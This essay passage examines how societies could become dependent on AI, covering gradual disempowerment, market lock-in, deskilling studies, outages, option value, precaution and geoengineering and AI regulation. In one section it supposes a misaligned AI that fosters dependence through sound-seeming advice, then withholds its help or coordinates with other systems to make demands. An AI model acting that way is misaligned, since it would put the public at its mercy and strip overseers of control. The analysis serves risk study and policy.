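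People have economic influence because they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies grow and sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work instead, less of the money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to produce what households want.

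This dependence could begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills they think AI will soon replace. A young person might reasonably decide not to spend ten years training as a radiologist. If many people make the same decision, hospitals will need the AI whether or not it works as well as expected.

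The state could change in a similar way. A government would have much less reason to represent its citizens if it relied on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from their work. In culture, AI systems could displace people as artists and even as companions. Governments could also use AI to influence what people believe and do, which would make it harder for them to organise. Changes in one area would reinforce changes in the others, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money to shape laws and public opinion.

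Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Gradual disempowerment worsens people's fallback, as the poison does in the plankton story, but it also strengthens the other side by reducing its need for their work. A general strike can halt a country whose output depends on workers, but it would barely slow one where AI did 95% of the work.

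Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, expected robot industries in a completely free market to price people out of existence, but he thought taxes could support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". The obvious reply from Kulveit and colleagues is that voters would be losing influence over the state at the same time. Much therefore depends on timing, since people would be more likely to keep such taxes if they secured them while the economy still needed people.

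People could also ask well-behaved AI systems to warn them if they are losing influence and to help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough. Competition is one reason to agree, because a company's AI could serve the company faithfully and still advise it to replace its staff. But the same AI might help a government write rules that applied to every company.

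The paper's argument is theoretical, and its own figures can support either side. Labour's share of American output has stayed stable through more than a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to earlier machines replacing people only in narrow tasks, and say that AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. A critic could answer that people have always found new work before. Permanent loss of control is also much harder to establish than dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not permanently disempower people as long as they have realistic ways to take those decisions back.

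### How a market can get stuck

People who notice a problem with an AI may be worse off if they stop using it while others continue than if they keep using it too. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because more engineers know how to repair it. Arthur showed that when two such technologies compete, small chance events can decide which one takes over the market, and the winner may be the worse of the two.

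Suppose hospitals are choosing between two AI systems, A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each customer a system already has adds 0.1 to its value for every hospital. The hospitals choose one at a time, in random order, and at first each picks its favourite. But if A ever gets 21 customers ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, which is more than the 2 by which some hospitals prefer B. Every later hospital will then choose A. One of the systems will eventually get that far ahead, on average after 441 purchases, but nobody can know beforehand which one.

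If A goes on to lead by 1,000 customers, its lead is worth 100 to each hospital. If a fault in A then costs every hospital 90, each would still lose by switching to B alone, although all would gain by switching together. A supplier could also raise its price by almost as much as the fault costs, which is a form of hold-up.

AI might weaken this kind of lock-in. MIRI notes that AI reduces the cost of switching, because it can convert old data and rebuild software that people once had to adapt by hand. That would make it easier for hospitals to leave A for B, but it would not help them manage without AI.

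### Do people lose their skills?

People become more dependent on AI if they forget how to do the work it does. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

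Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

But the clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the decline. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years'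 experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they might only have changed their habits.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the detection of advanced growths did not decline. Lost skill alone also can't easily explain why doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before it was introduced. A change in the patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline without AI after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they later described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

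In a larger test in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
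| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the AI. Their evidence is weaker for inexperienced doctors, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

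van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, object to calling such changes a loss. Doctors who no longer have to watch every frame so closely might pay more attention to other parts of the examination. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

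Experiments outside medicine are better evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, and about half of the people had an AI's help. The group with help did better at first. After the researchers removed the AI, this group solved 71% of the last three problems, a lower share than the people who had worked alone throughout.

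Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with the AI made them look more capable than they were. An employer who judged staff by their work with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would cope without it. People who worked more on their own during the experiment gained more ability, although they may have been more motivated to begin with.

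*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another experiment, in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of software tools. It cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Over thirty years, people never learning a skill could matter more than people forgetting it. Suppose a working life lasts forty years and everyone who starts after an AI arrives learns to work only with its help. Thirty years later, about a quarter of the workforce would still know how to work without it, and all of them would be within ten years of retirement. This could happen without any individual losing a skill. The Norwegian study can't rule out this kind of decline, because all of its doctors had already performed at least a hundred colonoscopies.

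### When three AI services failed together

Outages give some idea of what happens when people suddenly lose access to AI. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for about half an hour, and a second period of errors followed. Some Grok services were unavailable for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for the errors in Claude.

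*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counts more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Complaint counts are a poor measure of how much work stopped. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that outages are common, but that all three services rarely fail at once.

No one has confirmed a common cause, but SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, acknowledged an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. A customer who pays for two rival AI systems may therefore have less protection against outages than it thinks, because both could be running in the same building.

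A few hours without AI show little about the effects of a few months without it. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of how the ban affected programmers. The study found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only a few months old and much weaker than today's systems, so few people could have come to depend on it. A similar ban now would be more informative, but it would also cost the economy much more.

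### Why electricity has not enslaved anyone

Power companies do not rule their customers, even though rich societies depend on electricity as completely as Kaczynski feared they would depend on machines. MIRI reports that a 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States affected some 50 million people and led to as many as 90 deaths, and that some 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021.

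Electricity differs from AI because people decide what to use it for, and engineers understand how the grid works and can repair it when it fails. Kaczynski's argument applies to machines that make decisions people can no longer make for themselves. An AI that ran the grid would be much like any other piece of equipment if engineers could still take over, but it would put people in the position he describes if no engineer could follow how it ran the grid.

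Rival suppliers provide another defence, as they did in the bargaining example, because they can protect a customer from any one AI. But the firms that buy AI also compete with each other, and this makes all of them more dependent on AI. That competition drives both the careless investment firm and the replacement of workers in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

People can also rebuild skills, as the Norwegian results suggest. This works best where AI has taken over something people used to do. MIRI notes that without AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, researchers could still work out those shapes with the slower methods they used before. In the plankton story, people would have no old method to return to, and they might have to make new scientific discoveries before they could train anyone.

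### When the supplier has aims of its own

Unlike a power grid, an AI with aims of its own could choose when to withhold its help and from which governments. It could also encourage dependence long before it made any demand. Suppose it advises a health ministry to close an expensive training programme and gives an honest estimate of the savings. The ministry would find no false statement, and the advice might be sound by every measure the ministry uses.

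Ordinary dependence also avoids the main obstacles to the thirty-year plan, because there is no flaw to find and the AI doesn't need to be misaligned until people already rely on it. Replacing the AI often made that plan harder, but it could increase the risk from ordinary dependence. If people install a new model every year and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of thirty will be. People could go back to the previous year's model if they had kept it and it could still do the job.

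Even a misaligned AI would have limited leverage if different AI systems ran the hospitals, ports and power stations, unless those systems coordinated to withhold their services. A single model running all three could withhold them without coordinating with any other system.

Kaczynski considered a second possibility, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. A company or government that owned an indispensable AI could make demands much as China did with rare earths, even if the AI obeyed its owner perfectly. Today such a supplier needs employees, and enough of them might refuse to cut off a hospital or a city. If AI also did these employees' jobs, the owner would no longer need their consent.

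## How can a society use such inventions and still be able to withdraw?

People who consult an AI can protect themselves partly by preferring answers they can check, reverse and understand. An answer can have one of these qualities without the others. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician understands, and doctors can stop prescribing a pill without knowing how it works. Being able to reverse a decision matters most when the answer is hardest to check, as when a harm would take thirty years to appear.

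Stopping a technology is also easier than undoing its effects, as with the plankton's poison. A society can therefore really withdraw only if it can bear what happens afterward.

### When waiting pays

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when nobody knows what it will be worth to people later. If people preserve the land this year, they can still choose either option next year, but they lose that choice if they build on it. When people expect to learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value or, more strictly, quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value requires uncertainty, a step that people can't take back, and a chance to learn something before taking it.

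Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 150. If people adopt it everywhere at once and can't undo this, the expected value is 20 − 15 = 5. Suppose they instead use the first period for a small, reversible trial worth 2. If the trial always reveals the harm when there is one, they go on to full use in nine cases out of ten, and the expected value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

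Delaying full use helps only if it brings information. If the trial can't reveal the harm, full use afterwards carries the same risk as before but brings only one period of full benefits. The plan is then worth 2 + 10 − 15, or −3, and people would have done better to adopt the technology at once.

Most real trials fall in between. If a trial has a chance *q* of revealing the harm when there is one, the plan is worth 14*q* − 3, which is better than immediate adoption only if *q* is above about 57%. The five-year drug trial described earlier would have a much lower chance than that.

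Immediately adopting a technology that people can't test does well here because the harm is a loss of only 150. If the loss were more than 200, adopting at once would have a negative value, and people with an uninformative trial should use the technology only on a small scale or refuse it.

They could also prepare for a harm they can't foresee. Suppose they keep older methods working and train people to deal with damage, and this reduces the harm to 50.

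| Plan | Harm costs 150 | Harm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere at once | 5 | 15 |
| Trial that always reveals the harm, then full use if safe | 11 | 11 |
| Trial that never reveals the harm, then full use | −3 | 7 |

Preparation adds 10 to each of the two plans in which the harm arrives without warning, so it is worth up to 10. Unlike a trial, which is useful only if it can detect the harm, a fallback helps even if nobody saw the harm coming. For damage that appears as late as the plankton's, spending on the fallback would probably do more good than spending on longer trials.

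### What the safeguards cost

Limiting a technology to one region prevents the third step of the plankton story, in which people adopt it everywhere. If the poison affected only a fifth of the world, people's fallback in the earlier bargaining example might fall from 60 to 50 instead of to 10, and the AI would get 25 instead of 45. People would forgo four fifths of the benefit for as long as the limit lasted. The technology must also physically stay in the region. Governments can keep a drug or a roof paint within one country, but plankton would drift out of any region, and particles in the stratosphere spread around the globe.

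Without such limits, about 85% of American farmers' maize in 1970 carried a trait that saved seed companies from having to remove the plants' male flowers by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the southern corn leaf blight fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. The companies still had ordinary seed lines and could hire people to remove the flowers again, so they abandoned the trait within a few years. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, that the case prompted research into genetic diversity and vulnerability.

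Staged use means widening adoption step by step, with a pause for evidence after each step. It has the same weakness as the trial in the example, because a pause shorter than the delay before harm appears gives no warning. Four thirty-year stages would take more than a century. But governments could tie each stage to their ability to withdraw, which they can observe immediately. They might allow more seeding only while other climate measures could take over within five years, or use reflective particles to offset no more than the 0.4 °C of warming that they could let return without a termination shock. They would have to maintain the alternatives, but the protection wouldn't depend on anyone noticing the harm.

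Keeping human experts who can run and repair the technology weakens the AI's offer in the sixth step, when only the AI can design the microbe. Suppose an AI does the work of 1,000 engineers, and a country keeps 100 of them on full pay. The country gives up a tenth of the savings on wages. It also loses some efficiency, because the engineers must regularly work without the AI to keep their skills and teach them to newcomers. With that practice, the 100 engineers could keep a basic service going and train others. The country would also need researchers to repair unexpected damage, and they might still take too long.

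Their job would be much easier if people had initially chosen a design they understood. In the example, suppose people could repair a design themselves, which would reduce the harm from 150 to 50. That design would be worth choosing even if it yielded only 6 per period instead of 10, because its value would be 12 − 5 = 7, compared with 5 for the higher-yielding design.

Publishing the whole design lets more people look for flaws before adoption and helps them work out a repair afterwards. Inventors would lose some profit, although patents already require them to publish in return for a temporary monopoly. Misuse is a more serious problem, since instructions for an organism that spreads through the sea could help someone build a more harmful one. Governments could instead deposit such a design with a trusted body, which would release it to qualified laboratories if the supplier stopped cooperating.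 Software customers have similar arrangements, called escrow. Neither method would give people knowledge that the AI had not written down.

Several independent suppliers would give people an alternative when the AI sets its terms. Different remedies give more protection than different makers of the same one. Suppose two unrelated remedies each meet half the need, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that both are flawed is 1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 19%, compared with 10% for a single remedy. People would have trouble more often, but they would usually still have a working remedy while they dealt with it. They would also have to pay for two development programmes and monitor two sets of side effects.

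A rehearsed shutdown tests whether the other safeguards work. A power company that ran its grid without AI for one week a year would lose about 2% of the AI's yearly benefit, plus any damage from accidents. The company would discover problems while nobody was making demands, and a successful week would make a later refusal of the AI's terms more believable. Rehearsing a shutdown of solar geoengineering would involve little loss, because the particles fall slowly enough for a backup crew to practise taking over.

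Rehearsals, however, would not reveal a problem with the plankton programme until the fish began to die, because a season without seeding does no damage. People can't practise managing without a repair they don't yet know they need. They could at least store samples of seawater and plankton every year, in laboratories that don't rely on the AI. When the fish died, researchers could see when the compound first appeared and how it had changed, which might save years of work.

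These measures are harder for one country to take alone. A government that pays to maintain standby crews and older methods will have higher costs than its neighbours, and if the technology affects the whole planet, their lack of preparation will hurt that country too.

### Rules that already exist

Governments already have some common rules on geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, adopted a decision that covers all large-scale methods. The decision, published in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have considered the risks. A footnote defines geoengineering broadly enough to include reflective particles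 and carbon-absorbing plankton.

The decision exempts small studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and assess the possible effects beforehand. This resembles the small trial in the option-value example, and its usefulness is limited by what such studies can reveal. The decision requires people to know enough before they begin, but it does not require that they be able to stop.

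The decision also has little force. When the convention's secretariat asked members in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to carry it out, it received replies from Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. Members reaffirmed it by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024), a campaign group that calls the decision a moratorium. In another decision, recorded in InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, members acknowledged that general duties such as environmental impact assessment "would still form an incomplete basis for global regulation".

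The rules for the sea are more specific. In 2008 the members of the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste in the ocean, decided that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to make plankton bloom. In 2013 the members adopted an amendment that would make this restriction binding and let them regulate other marine geoengineering methods later.

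The amendment has still not taken effect. Two thirds of the treaty's members must accept it. There were 43 members when PortNews (2013) reported its adoption, and even that number would require 29 acceptances. *Marine geoengineering*, from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, lists nine as of 2025, all but one from Europe. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) records that countries at that year's meeting heard again that more acceptances were needed. Until the amendment takes effect, the earlier, weaker resolutions apply.

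The number of marine geoengineering projects, including some by private companies, is already growing before the amendment takes effect, and the same meeting issued a statement about this growth. The amendment might also fail to cover an engineered plankton, because ocean fertilisation is the only method it lists so far, and lawyers could argue about whether releasing a living strain is the same as adding nutrients.

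The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the AI rather than its inventions. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help keep electricity and water supplies safe. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them during use can understand their limits, guard against trusting them automatically, override their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

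Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can stop them. That is little help if people depend on a system too much to stop it, and Article 14 does not make a water company show that it could supply water without its AI. An AI that only suggests designs to scientists would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

European financial law comes closer to what the scenario requires. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep tested exit plans for the outside computing services that support their critical functions. If hospitals, power companies and fisheries had the same duty for AI, they would at least have to find out how long leaving a supplier would take, though an exit plan would work only if they had something to switch to.

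### The cost of refusing

A rule strict enough to keep out every dangerous remedy would also keep out safe ones. Suppose an AI designs a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year, and people wait thirty years to make sure that it has no late effects. During that time, 1.5 million people die whom the drug would have saved. If early use had a 1% chance of eventually killing ten million people, it would cause 100,000 deaths on average, far fewer than waiting. Waiting would save more lives only if that chance were above 15%.

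At the present rate of about 0.25 °C a decade, delaying a climate remedy by thirty years would allow 0.75 °C of warming that the remedy might have prevented. Some effects of that warming, such as the extinction of species, would be as permanent as any harm the remedy could cause. Option value can therefore be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait.

Critics of precaution often point to nuclear power. The risk analyst John Graham has argued that the United States became deeply dependent on fossil fuels because it stopped building nuclear plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had collapsed before the accident, largely because of high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Utilities ordered only 11 nuclear units between 1975 and 1978. This explains well why the plants were not built, but it doesn't include an estimate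 of how many deaths from coal smoke they would have prevented. People who turned down an AI's remedy would need a similar estimate.

### How common are false alarms?

Most of the historical cases of delayed harm came from a collection of warnings that had proved right. Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms instead. They gathered 88 cases that writers had presented as needless regulation, and counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was not real.

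Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in about another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In the rest, governments had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the action had replaced one risk with another.

One of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One expert had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare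 disease of the nerves. The syndrome affected one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, or about 200 to 400 people in all.

The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented a repeat, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 6%. Hansen and Tickner are also reluctant to call the decision a mistake, given what people knew then. But the vaccine was a precaution that millions of people received before anyone knew its rare side effects, and storing it would have kept open the choice of never using it.

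Food irradiation kills bacteria with radiation. The American food regulator withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after a review found harmful effects in animals, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. By one official estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year, or about $750 million over fifteen years. The delay did limited damage because factories could also reduce contamination through better hygiene. Hansen and Tickner conclude that good alternatives make a false alarm less harmful, so a fallback that protects people from a bad invention also limits the harm of wrongly refusing a good one.

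The other two were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to people, and a government decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case the blight returned in force.

The four false alarms in 88 cases don't give a reliable rate at which precaution goes wrong, because roughly thirty cases are undecided. If all of those turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise to about 34. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their chapter also appears in a publication that argues for more precaution. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, says that much of the opposition comes from vested interests worried about short-term costs.

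A larger problem is that the 88 cases include only products and dangers that people argued about in public. If fear of regulation stops a company from developing a drug, nobody finds out whether the drug would have worked. The same would be true of most AI inventions that people refused, so a society that refused too many could keep believing it had lost nothing by being cautious.

Hansen and Tickner recommend designing decisions so that people can revise them as evidence comes in. A ban could expire unless regulators renewed it, which would force them to reconsider inventions they had refused. A permit could expire in the same way, but this would protect people only if they could still manage without the technology when the permit ended.

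Refusing an invention can also weaken people's bargaining position. In the earlier example, slower climate measures gave them a fallback of 60 before they adopted anything. If they turned down the plankton and also neglected those measures, further warming might reduce their fallback to 30. The next AI with a remedy could then get 35 instead of 20, even if its invention had no hidden flaw. People would also have less time to test the remedy or train anyone to run it.
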